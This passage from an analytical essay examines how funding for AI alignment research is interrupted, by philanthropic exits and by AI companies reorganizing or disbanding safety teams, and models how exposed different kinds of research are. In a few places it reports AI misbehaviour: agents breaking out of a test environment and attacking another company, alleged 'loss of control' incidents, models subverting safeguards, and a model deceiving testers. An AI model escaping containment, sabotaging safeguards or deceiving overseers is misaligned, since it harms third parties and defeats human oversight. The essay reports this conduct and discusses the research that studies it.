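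Oliver Habryka disagreed with Moskovitz at length. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which maintains LessWrong, a discussion site where much early writing about alignment appeared. He thought the foundation was excluding particular methods, associations and conclusions, although the announcement described a shorter list of priorities. If he was right, the cuts could also harm areas that kept their funding, because researchers who depended on the foundation would learn which conclusions to avoid. Moskovitz conceded that he had needed "broad strokes" because attempts to pick out individual grants had not worked.

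Another participant doubted that the exits would protect anyone's reputation, because most of the bad press had been about work that Good Ventures was still funding. Moskovitz expected bad press to continue but thought there would be less of it with fewer controversial grants. Neither offered evidence to settle this. Moskovitz's point about his own attention is harder to dispute, since he was describing the limits of his time.

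Habryka had a stake in the argument because, by his account, Open Philanthropy had kept him waiting six months the previous year before declining to fund any of Lightcone's projects except LessWrong. He said this was a large part of why he stopped working on Lightspeed Grants, a program meant to let donors other than Tallinn share one process for choosing grants. The program had organized $9.62 million in grants in 2023, all with Tallinn's money. Habryka accepted that Open Philanthropy could reasonably have thought Tallinn better placed to pay for it. Moskovitz replied that he also wanted more donors in the field, and took a good deal of responsibility for the lost time.

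Both decisions were later partly reversed. About three years after the Lightspeed round, Lightcone opened Lightcone Commons, which was similar and partly funded by Moskovitz. By October 2025, Good Ventures was again willing to consider funding work on digital minds, as well as a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work.

The foundation's silence about its limits may have harmed grantees more than the limits themselves. A commenter on *lukeprog's quick takes*, a forum thread started by the Coefficient grantmaker Luke Muehlhauser, argued that a funder this important to a field should state plainly which niches it will not fund, so that others can adjust. For example, someone who knew that a niche had no large donor might take a well-paid job and fund it themselves. The commenter did not criticize donors for declining work that conflicts with their values.

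### A fund that ran short of grantmakers

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 while it still had money and an interest in alignment. It had paid for small, early projects since 2017, often by supporting individuals, with typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000. According to Manifund, it gave around $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, in 100 to 200 grants. In 2025 it made 20 grants totaling $1.2 million. It had about $3.7 million left when it closed, enough for three more years at the 2025 rate.

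The Long-Term Future Fund lacked staff time. Most of its managers ran organizations or did research and reviewed applications on the side. They chose this arrangement because they wanted people who did the work to judge it, but it left them less time for the fund. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues described their report on the fund's *July 2021* grants as "substantially delayed." In 2023 the fund put some applications on hold. One applicant wrote under *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* that they had applied at the end of April, emailed twice over four months and heard nothing. The fund apologized for the delay and the missed emails.

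Four months of silence can have the same effect as a rejection on someone waiting to hear whether they can afford to do research next year. It can be worse, because a rejected applicant knows to look for another job.

The departing managers said they were closing the fund mainly because they had other work they considered more valuable, and because many of the grants they liked best, to individuals, companies and groups close to politics, created legal complications for its host charity. They added that other funders now ran large programs for small grants, which had hardly existed in 2017.

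The charity opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, at the same time. The new fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and received about $0.9 million of the old fund's money. The remaining $2.8 million was reserved for existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, which imported their applications. This exit was far more orderly than FTX's, but the new fund had made no grants public by November 1 and warned on its application form of longer waits than usual.

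BlueDot Impact had meanwhile become a much larger source of small grants. By November 2026 it had made 1,181 rapid grants, averaging about $3,000, and 95 grants for people changing careers, averaging about $59,000. The total of $9.15 million exceeds what the Long-Term Future Fund gave in a normal year, though some of it went to biosecurity. But BlueDot made almost all of these grants in 2026, too late for people who needed a salary in 2025. The grants also depend more on Coefficient, which supports BlueDot and in September transferred its career-transition program to BlueDot, with a grant to run it.

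The closure also delayed other people's donations. Giving What We Can, a charity that helps people choose where to donate, had relied on the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund to distribute gifts meant to reduce global catastrophic risks. Both were closing, according to the charity's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026). Its researchers approached eight possible replacements and found only one ready for evaluation, a fund for nuclear weapons policy. Most of the money donated from October 2026 onward will therefore not be distributed until the researchers finish further evaluations in early 2027. They expect regular quarterly grants to resume from the second quarter of that year.

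### A withdrawn recommendation

On September 30, 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced the results of its main round. Three days later it withdrew its recommendation of a grant to John Wentworth, a researcher known for theoretical work on how intelligent systems form concepts. The fund said it had learned after the announcement of public statements by Wentworth that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF." Wentworth had already received a Speculation Grant, a payment made through the fund's faster process, but the fund's donors would not pay the rest of the recommended money.

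Manifund's account of the decision omits the content of the statements, the size of the grant and any reply from Wentworth, so it is not enough to judge whether the decision was fair. The fund's stated reason concerned his public remarks, not the quality of his research. The decision counts as an interruption of his funding if the test is whether the same results would otherwise have won the money. That does not make it improper, since donors may reasonably care about more than research results.

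The fund lowered the round's recommended total from $64.58 million to $63.13 million in the two weeks after the announcement. The $1.45 million difference roughly indicates the sums involved, but other recommendations may also have changed. The fund had warned applicants that details could change. A recommendation is only advice to a donor, so a researcher who resigns from a job or signs a lease before the payment arrives is taking a risk.

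The withdrawal did not extend to related research. In the same round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $203,000 for technical research at the Agent Foundations Field Network, which studies the basic theory of what an agent is and how it pursues goals. Moskovitz was to provide $166,000 of that and Tallinn $37,000.

### Pledges that lapsed

The Navigation Fund, the foundation of cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced that it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund reports that this money seems not to have materialized and that the foundation's website no longer includes the figure. Giving that amount would have made the foundation the fifth-largest funder in Manifund's table for 2025.

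Nobody lost a signed grant, so this was not an interruption, but an announced pledge can still affect other people's decisions. A donor who believes that $20 million is coming may give to something else, and a researcher may start an organization hoping to receive some of it. When a pledge lapses without an announcement, neither knows when to change plans. The same foundation did take over Good Ventures' support for research on insect welfare through 2026, so it was not unreliable in every field.

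Other programs have ended or stalled with more warning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI companies, set up an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million in October 2023. It distributed most of the money in 2024 and 2025 and appears to be winding the fund down. The Future of Life Institute has paused its doctoral fellowships and is not taking applications in the fall of 2026. Schmidt Sciences was due to announce the results of two calls for AI safety research in the summer of 2026 but had announced neither by November 1. The grants may still be awarded, but a university group waiting for a decision has to choose whether to admit a student before it knows if it has funding.

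### How quickly others stepped in

| Withdrawal | Money involved | Notice | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTX Future Fund, 2022 | About $160 million committed, part of it unpaid | None | Open Philanthropy invited applications within weeks; Tallinn's giving more than doubled the next year |
| Good Ventures, 2024 | Under about $19 million a year, all fields | Grantees told before the public; length not published | Digital minds eligible again by October 2025 |
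| Long-Term Future Fund, 2025–2026 | About $4 million to $5 million a year | None for the decline; live applications transferred at closure | BlueDot's grants grew in 2026; successor opened in August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund and Wentworth, 2026 | Not published | Three days after the award was announced | The fund still supported related theory |
| Navigation Fund | $20 million a year announced | None | No direct replacement |

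How much notice donors gave depended more on why they withdrew than on how much money was involved. Bankruptcy gave the Future Fund's staff no opportunity to plan. Good Ventures had billions of dollars and could have taken as long as it liked to withdraw. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund could have announced in 2024 or 2025 that they would be making far fewer grants, but applicants had to infer this from unanswered emails.

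Lost funding was replaced faster when another funder already had staff and procedures. Open Philanthropy could review FTX's grantees soon after FTX collapsed because it already knew many of them. A comparable successor to Lightspeed Grants took three years to appear, although people who could run one were available throughout. A new fund also needs time to hire and to earn donors' trust, which is why Giving What We Can would not simply transfer its recommendation to the Transformative AI Fund.

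Most of the replacements relied on the same two fortunes. Moskovitz and Tuna's money paid for Open Philanthropy's response to FTX and part of BlueDot's growth, Tallinn's paid for the larger rounds of 2023, and Moskovitz and Tallinn both gave to Lightcone Commons. These recoveries are therefore weak evidence that the field could recover from losing Moskovitz and Tuna.

None of these withdrawals is known to have ended a whole alignment agenda. Other people working on theory like Wentworth's still received grants, and Lightcone survived without Good Ventures. Research on digital minds, which is not strictly alignment research, came closest to losing its main potential funder, for about a year. The identifiable losses were projects, such as Lightspeed Grants, and the plans of individual applicants. A drop from at least 100 small grants a year to 20 must have changed some careers, since these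 grants often paid for a person's first months in the field.

This may also reflect the period, because total funding for AI safety grew quickly after 2023 and a good group that lost one donor had a fair chance of finding another. Researchers who lost a grant while every donor was cutting back would have a harder time replacing it.

### Withdrawals that leave no record

Each of these cases became public for an unusual reason. FTX's bankruptcy went through the courts, Moskovitz argued with his critics publicly, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had already published the recommendation it withdrew. More often, a donor quietly declines the next application, and the grantee also has a reason to keep quiet, because other donors may take the refusal as a sign of poor work.

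Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantmaking process, said in September 2026 that it had not facilitated some applications that the evaluators recommended for funding. These applicants do not appear in a list of successful grants.

Public grant lists are incomplete, so comparing them from year to year does not reliably show which grantees a donor has quietly dropped. The Long-Term Future Fund's public database lacks about 123 of its 823 grants, worth $4.9 million, and as of November 2026 Coefficient's did not include its $160 million grant to Resolution. A grantee missing from such a list may have lost its funding, finished its project, found another donor or received a grant that nobody entered.

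## How AI companies start, move and close alignment teams

An alignment researcher at an AI company depends on managers for a salaried job, computing time, access to unreleased models, and permission to publish. The researcher has no grant to lose, but managers can change any of these things without a vote and without waiting for a contract to end, and outsiders may never hear about it.

Large experiments need many graphics processing units (GPUs), specialized chips that the company also needs to train and run its products. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI's managers reassessed computing budgets every quarter. Researchers who started something new between reviews could ask for extra "flex" capacity. According to *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, by early 2026 OpenAI researchers had to apply to top executives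 for computing credits, as researchers do at other large technology companies.

Access to a company's models is hard for outside funders to replace. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside evaluators use some of the same resources as its own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These resources include source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved copies of models from different stages of training. Without such access, a foundation that hires a researcher away from OpenAI usually cannot fund the same experiments.

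Control over publication is harder to observe. TechBriefly (2026) reported that one researcher who left OpenAI described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and promoting the company. Former employees could also lose their vested shares for criticizing OpenAI publicly. In May 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never enforced this rule and was changing it. The rule helps explain why much of what outsiders know about closed teams comes from anonymous sources.

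### The Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on July 5, 2023. The company then aligned its models mainly by training them on people's judgments of their answers. It expected this method to fail for AI systems much smarter than humans, because people could no longer tell good answers from bad ones. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, were to lead the team, which aimed to solve the core of this problem within four years.

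They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. To make the system trustworthy, they first needed a way for AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems. They would then search the model for problematic behavior and signs of trouble in its internal workings. Finally, they would train misaligned models to check whether their methods could detect them.

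For this work, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that the team never received close to 20 percent and that executives routinely refused its requests for flex capacity. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

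It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. One of Kahn's sources described three possible readings. The table applies them to the computing capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023, on a scale where 100 is one year's use of all that capacity.

| Reading of the pledge | First year | Fourth year | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
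| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1% a year at first, the rest at the end | 1 | 17 | 20 |

If the team received far less than 20 percent in its first ten months, it did not get what it was due under the first reading. Under the other two readings, OpenAI could still have been on schedule. OpenAI might also have counted work done elsewhere in the company, because it had pledged the computing power to the problem rather than to this one team and had said it expected many teams to contribute.

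Even on the most generous reading, the pledge was for a fifth of the computing capacity OpenAI had in July 2023. If that capacity doubled every year, the pledged amount would be a tenth of the total after one year and a fortieth after three.

OpenAI's pledge resembled an authorization by Congress, since it approved four years of work but left the resources to later decisions. Four years of quarterly budgets mean 15 renewals after the first allocation. Even if each renewal independently had a 95 percent chance of success, a team would have only a 46 percent chance of keeping its full allocation throughout.

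### Why the team closed

In November 2023, Sutskever and other members of OpenAI's board voted to fire Altman. The staff rebelled and Altman returned. Sutskever lost his seat on the board and never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team had more trouble getting computing time after this. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its share. A sixth source said the shortage had existed from the start.

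The team still published one substantial result, in December 2023. Its researchers used a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one, as a small-scale version of people supervising systems smarter than themselves. According to one source, the lack of computing power limited the team's work on its more ambitious ideas.

Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggled for computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company.

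OpenAI described the change as integrating the team's work more deeply into its research groups, which had begun "weeks ago," according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). If so, managers had started to break up the team before its leaders' departures became public. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that the company had to keep raising the standard of its safety work to match the stakes of each new model, and called for rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop."

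Kahn interpreted this as a shift from theoretical work on future models to testing models under development. But the Superalignment team had also planned to experiment on existing models. It differed in its aim, which was to prepare for much more capable models.

The closure looks more like an interruption than a judgment on the results. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and did not suggest that his research had failed. The team was less than a year into a four-year plan, and much of its trouble followed a fight over who should run the company. But if the sixth source was right about the early shortage, OpenAI had never fully funded the plan.

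OpenAI made John Schulman, a co-founder, the scientific lead for its alignment work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves 'Superalignment Team,' Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*. He left about three months later. Fortune (2024) named him among eight people who had left by August, including Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu.

The research agenda partly survived because other employers wanted these researchers. Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024 to continue the same line of research, and Schulman followed in August. Sutskever founded the company Safe Superintelligence. The nonprofit Resolution also plans to use AI systems to speed up alignment research. None of this restored the original program, because researchers who moved had to start again with different models, code and colleagues.

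### Reorganizations since 2024

OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam and disbanded it about 16 months later. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven employees moved to other teams and that Achiam became "chief futurist." *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the reassignments.

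The two reports differ on the team's purpose. Ropek cites OpenAI's description of work to keep AI systems safe and aligned with human values, whereas Platformer describes a team that promoted the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. If Platformer is right, the closure set back alignment research much less than the team's name suggests.

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who already led alignment, and made her vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after two years in the post. In a memo obtained by WIRED, chief research officer Mark Chen wrote that the demands on safety were increasing because OpenAI was training and releasing models faster. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that the company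 had put its safety organization under a research leader.

Glaese comes from alignment and has a senior position in research, so she may be able to win the computing time that the Superalignment team could not get after Sutskever left. But she has to weigh safety work against the company's other research, and staff who disagree with her choice have no separate safety executive to appeal to.

The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether new models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied the report, and a spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

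Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that both sides describe nearly the same arrangement, with senior staff in existing teams each responsible for one kind of risk. They disagree about whether that still counts as a Preparedness team. Nobody appears to have lost a job, but in Constantin's account no single team now sees all the risks together.

Several safety leaders left OpenAI at about the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Achiam also left, about six months after becoming chief futurist. The departures mean that researchers have to explain long projects to new managers, much as AI laboratories had to in the 1970s when DARPA changed its directors. They do not by themselves show that OpenAI wanted less safety research, because Brockman was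 replacing many senior executives before an expected IPO.

Demis Hassabis stepped down as CEO of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in August 2026. He became chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, to concentrate on longer-term work. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the laboratory, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, links the restructuring to delayed models and a string of departures.

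Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google would move a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs organization in early September, closer to the staff who handle lobbying and public policy. Some people inside the company worried that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models. Reviewing models for risks overlaps with alignment research but differs from it, so the move is weak evidence about DeepMind's technical alignment groups.

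Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI products. Companies can also change their public promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported.

### The companies' joint fund

AI companies also fund some outside research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, paid for its AI Safety Fund jointly with Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Together they contributed a little over $10 million, less than BlueDot Impact expects to give away in 2026 alone.

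The fund awarded its first grants in April 2024 and asked for more proposals late that year. In June 2025 the Meridian Institute, the nonprofit that ran the fund, announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over management of the fund. So applicants for grants from four of the world's leading AI developers also depended on a small nonprofit staying open.

In December 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals. Their grants totaled more than $5 million and averaged about $450,000. Most of the projects dealt with biological or cyber risks, or tested what AI agents can do. Apollo Research's project was among the closest to alignment research, since it aimed to build monitors that catch AI agents secretly working against their instructions.

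The fund then set aside its remaining money for narrow projects on urgent problems. An August 2026 copy of Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page shows no news after the December grants, and Manifund had found no new grantees by November. The Forum has not announced that the fund is closing, but if the fund's backers add no money, it will end when the existing money runs out, and none of the four companies will have to announce a withdrawal.

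Companies have also supported newer outside programs. OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of Britain's Alignment Project. In September 2026 Mercor, which supplies human experts for AI training, committed $5 million to safety research on subjects including misalignment and agents escaping from test environments. Google DeepMind joined several other funders in offering up to $10 million in total for research on the safety of interacting AI agents. These programs may replace the joint fund's money, but each has its own priorities and rules.

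### Does commercial need protect alignment research?

Company funding for alignment research could be steadier than philanthropy. A donor can lose interest in alignment, but a company that sells AI systems needs them to do what customers ask, whatever its executives think about the distant future. If its agents attack other firms, it faces lawsuits, angry customers and new regulation. As its models become more capable, its need for alignment research should grow, and so should the revenue to pay for it.

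After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators the same access that employees have, matching a pledge by Anthropic. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, examining whether training rewarded models for subverting safeguards and whether OpenAI could detect a model that tried to do so. METR will study alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behavior.

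These agreements add people, computing power and access to alignment work, but they came after a public failure and under political pressure. OpenAI linked them to its commitments under the White House accord of September 2026. California sued the company around the same time, alleging 80 incidents of "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. If California is right, commercial incentives led OpenAI to do too little safety work until the damage became visible.

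In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Apollo can publish unfavorable findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. Apollo also needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing what it learns from talking to employees, unless it can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may tell readers so.

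The opposing argument is that commercial need protects only research that helps with current products. The clearest example is the Superalignment team, which worked on systems that did not yet exist. It lost its computing time and was then dissolved as a separate team, while OpenAI kept testing the models it was about to release. In December 2025, Altman sent staff a "code red" memo calling for improvements to ChatGPT. In the months before and after the memo, OpenAI often refused requests for computing power from researchers who did not work on language models, or gave them too little to test their ideas.

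Even the teams behind Sora and DALL-E, which generate videos and images, felt neglected because their work was less relevant to ChatGPT. Both were already products, so commercial use did not protect a team from a change in priorities. Chen disputed the general criticism, telling the Financial Times that OpenAI remained committed to long-term foundational research and that releasing products improved its science by providing faster feedback.

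The reorganizations support each argument on a different point. Jobs have been fairly secure. OpenAI reassigned the 25 people on the Superalignment team and the seven on Mission Alignment, and nobody appears to have lost a job in the dispute over Preparedness. But the groups and their plans were much less secure, as at Edinburgh after Lighthill's report. Preparedness fits neither argument well, because its assessments were directly useful for releasing new models and OpenAI rearranged the work anyway.

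The research that is useful to a product also changes as AI improves. In 2023, the concern that a model might secretly work against its developers was mainly about future systems. By late 2026, OpenAI was paying attention to this risk in models that its own staff used every day. Companies may therefore fund work on some of the Superalignment team's questions again because their products need it. But the team had wanted four years to prepare for systems smarter than people, and a company that waits until it has such a system to sell may not have that long.

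## How exposed different kinds of alignment work are

Two alignment groups can lose the same funder and suffer very different damage, mostly because of four quantities: the share *s* of the budget that the funder pays, the probability *q* that the funder leaves in a given year, the group's reserves *R* in months of its full budget, and the number of months *t* it needs to find a replacement.

After a funder leaves, the group has to cover only the missing share, so its reserves last *R*/*s* months. It then works at a reduced level until new money arrives. Its expected loss, in years of output per year, is

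*q* × *s* × max(0, *t* − *R*/*s*) / 12

The "max" sets the loss to zero if the reserves outlast the search.

Suppose a group has enough reserves to cover its full budget for six months, needs 18 months to replace a funder, and faces a 10 percent chance each year that a given funder leaves. If one funder pays 80 percent of the budget, the reserves last 7.5 months after that funder leaves. For the remaining 10.5 months, the group loses 80 percent of its output, or 0.7 years of work. With a 10 percent chance of this each year, the expected loss is between three and four weeks of work per year.

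The formula multiplies out to *q* × max(0, *st* − *R*)/12, so a reserve of *st* months' budget would remove the risk from a single exit. For this group, that is 14.4 months. If its largest funder paid only 25 percent of the budget, 4.5 months would be enough.

### Funders who leave together

With four funders each providing 25 percent of the funding, the same group therefore loses no work if one leaves. It loses 0.25 years of work if two leave at once, 0.625 years if three do, and a full year if all four do. If the funders decide independently, the chance that two leave in the same year is 4.9 percent, and the chances of three or four leaving are far smaller. The expected loss is about 0.015 years of work, roughly a fifth of the loss with one dominant funder.

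If the four funders always leave together, the expected loss is 0.10, the same as if a single funder paid for everything and worse than if one funder paid for 80 percent.

Real funders fall in between. Suppose a shared event, such as a market crash, makes every funder leave at once, and each can also leave for its own reasons. In the table, each funder's total chance of leaving stays at 10 percent a year.

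| Yearly chance of the shared event | Expected loss, four equal funders | Expected loss, eight equal funders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.015 | 0.003 |
| 2% | 0.030 | 0.022 |
| 5% | 0.054 | 0.050 |
| 10% (every exit is shared) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With four funders, an event that affects all of them once in 50 years doubles the expected loss. If it comes once in 20 years, going from four funders to eight lowers the loss by only about 6 percent, so a director gains very little by recruiting four more donors with the same kind of fortune.

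The table probably understates the harm from shared events because it uses an 18-month search in every case. In a crash, other groups are also looking for money. If the search then takes 30 months, a group that loses all four funders loses two years of work instead of one.

Research on other nonprofits does not clearly favor having many sources of income. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health?*, scholars who reviewed decades of studies call the findings "messy and conflicting." *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* examined 11,335 emergency nonprofits from 2003 to 2020 and found that diversification harmed their finances. Bridgespan's *How Small and Midsize US Nonprofits Get Their Funding* reports that most of these nonprofits rely mainly on one category of funding. Bridgespan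 would count an organization with 20 private donors and no other income as concentrated, so its finding bears more on whether a research nonprofit should start selling services than on whether it should look for a second donor.

### Three kinds of alignment work

The formula gives rough figures for three typical cases, based on guessed inputs. Each figure is a fraction of the group's own output, so a small fraction for a large laboratory can mean many lost researcher-years.

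| | Chance of exit per year | Funder's share | Reserves | Time to replace | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent theorist | 20% | 100% | 3 months | 6 months | 0.05 |
| Nonprofit laboratory with a large grant | 10% | 90% | 6 months | 24 months | 0.13 |
| Company interpretability team | 20% | 100% | None | 6 months | 0.10 |

#### An independent theorist

A theorist who works alone needs little besides a salary, which many funders could cover if one withdrew. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has about 40 people who can each approve quick grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. An applicant has to persuade only one of them. BlueDot takes 12 days on average to decide on grants for people moving into the field.

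Even when funders decide quickly, though, researchers may not replace lost funding quickly, because many people apply and the grants are small. Manifund's grantmaking.ai program funded 33 of 581 applications in 2026, with an average grant of about $30,000. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. A theorist who lives on $100,000 a year would spend a $30,000 grant in less than four months. If finding new funding takes a year instead of six months, the expected loss triples from 0.05 to 0.15.

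The funders also rely on some of the same people's judgment, so a theorist rejected by two funds may have failed to convince the same person both times. Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, and both are on Lightcone Commons' list of evaluators for 2026. Lowe Lundin, who runs the Transformative AI Fund, is also on that list.

The legal complications that helped close the Long-Term Future Fund also hurt individuals. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, a departing manager describes gradually starting to avoid grants that would be difficult for the host charity. The successor fund still accepts applications from individuals, and the charity is trying to make those applications easier to handle.

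Theoretical work is easy to transfer because another researcher can build on a published proof without buying equipment or asking a company's permission. But often nobody else is pursuing the same idea, and the theorist may not return to it after a funding gap. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* warns that people who cannot get money in time may choose a doctorate or a secure job instead. A doctorate might let them continue the same research, but many jobs would not.

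The formula leaves out this kind of loss because it assumes that work resumes when the money does. Suppose one exit in ten ends a research career that would have lasted ten more years. That adds 0.2 years to the theorist's expected yearly loss, four times the loss from the gap itself.

#### A nonprofit laboratory with a large grant

In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), Jack Lewars, who runs a firm that advises major donors, proposes testing a grantee's dependence by asking whether any other funder could pay most of its budget if its main funder left. He thinks the answer is often no, in AI safety and in other fields where Coefficient Giving works. Lewars acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he also manages a small fund that would benefit if donors spread their money more widely. However, the published figures mostly support him on the largest laboratories.

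Coefficient's grant to Redwood Research is more than $35 million a year, so a new majority funder would have to give more than $17.5 million a year. Macroscopic's largest grants are $15 million, according to Manifund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund would have to spend more than a quarter of its 2026 main round on Redwood. The OpenAI Foundation has enough money but no way to apply for AI safety grants. Several funders could share the cost, but Redwood would then have to persuade all of them.

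A list of supporters can hide this dependence. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names several principal supporters for the commitments the laboratory received in 2025. One of them, Coefficient, recommended $28.7 million over three years that September, according to grant text copied in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*. If FAR.AI's total includes the whole grant, the grant made up as much as 96 percent of it.

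A long grant gives a laboratory some protection. A funder that has signed a three-year grant is unlikely to withdraw in the first year, so most of the risk comes at renewal, and the director can start looking for money a year or more ahead. A theorist on a one-year grant has much less warning.

If a large laboratory runs out of money, its published papers and code would remain useful, and AI companies would probably hire many of its staff. But the group would break up and lose its unwritten knowledge. Those who joined companies might also have to stop publishing, or work on safety problems in a current product.

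#### A company interpretability team

Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal workings produce its answers. Those at an AI company have one funder and no reserves of their own. The table assumes that managers break up such a team once in five years and that its members need six months to resume similar work elsewhere. Many would do better, since companies have usually reassigned safety staff instead of dismissing them.

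The team's access to models is harder to replace. AI Forge, the US government program for universities, covers interpretability, and so did one of the two Schmidt Sciences calls whose results are overdue. Schmidt's interpretability page no longer mentions a future round. Either program could pay a researcher's salary, but neither can give access to an unreleased model without the model owner's permission.

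How much of the work survives depends on the research question. A researcher who leaves can keep developing a general method for finding concepts inside a model by testing it on models that anyone can download. An investigation of why one company's newest model deceives its testers requires access that only the company can restore, so its replacement time *t* has no limit. Outside evaluators with access to the model might continue part of the investigation, as some now can at OpenAI, for as long as the company keeps its agreement with them.

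### Where the historical analogy holds

The Super Collider is a poor guide to alignment research because an unfinished collider is of little use, while alignment work comes in small pieces. A $25,000 grant can pay for a pilot project that produces its own results. A small theory group has few fixed costs, so halving its budget roughly halves its output, whereas halving the yearly budget in the earlier accelerator example raised the total cost by 150 percent. Alignment research also has no partly built tunnel with $9 billion left to pay that a legislature could cancel.

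This advantage is getting smaller as organizations grow. Coefficient Giving says it made most of its grants of over $20 million for global catastrophic risks in 2026, and it encourages grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets and higher salaries. A laboratory with 100 employees and long computing contracts cannot cut spending as easily as a theorist can, although it could still finish some projects and drop others.

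Funding for alignment is also growing, which makes it easier to replace a lost donor. But rapid funding growth did not last in fusion after 1977 or in AI after 1986.

Because private donors provide most of the money, no single vote can stop the field. But the field has no constituency to defend it. The Senate saved the Super Collider once, in 1992, and the space station had contractors in many districts. If Coefficient declines a renewal, no second chamber can restore the money, and few voters would notice. Governments may not step in quickly. The Next Web reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, described philanthropy as paying for public goods until regulators are ready, and said the American and British AI safety institutes had struggled to keep staff.

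American AI research in the 1970s is a much closer parallel. DARPA was the field's main sponsor, as Coefficient is for alignment research. It never abandoned the field, but its managers changed what they wanted, and researchers adjusted their work to fit. Something similar could happen to alignment researchers, and the formula would not reflect it because it counts only a funder's exit. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where grantees asked what Coefficient would think of an idea. This is one person's account, but it suggests that a dominant funder can influence a research agenda before it rejects any application.

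The analogy is weaker for short grants. The two- and three-year grants of 2025 and 2026 last longer than the yearly appropriations for fusion and the Super Collider, and a private donor can pay each installment without approval from Congress. But small grantees still often have funding for a year or less.

Alignment work that depends on company models most closely resembles fusion research, where researchers could not continue an experiment after the government closed the machine. But fusion researchers in Europe and Japan had their own large tokamaks. When a company withdraws an unreleased model, outsiders may have nothing comparable to study.

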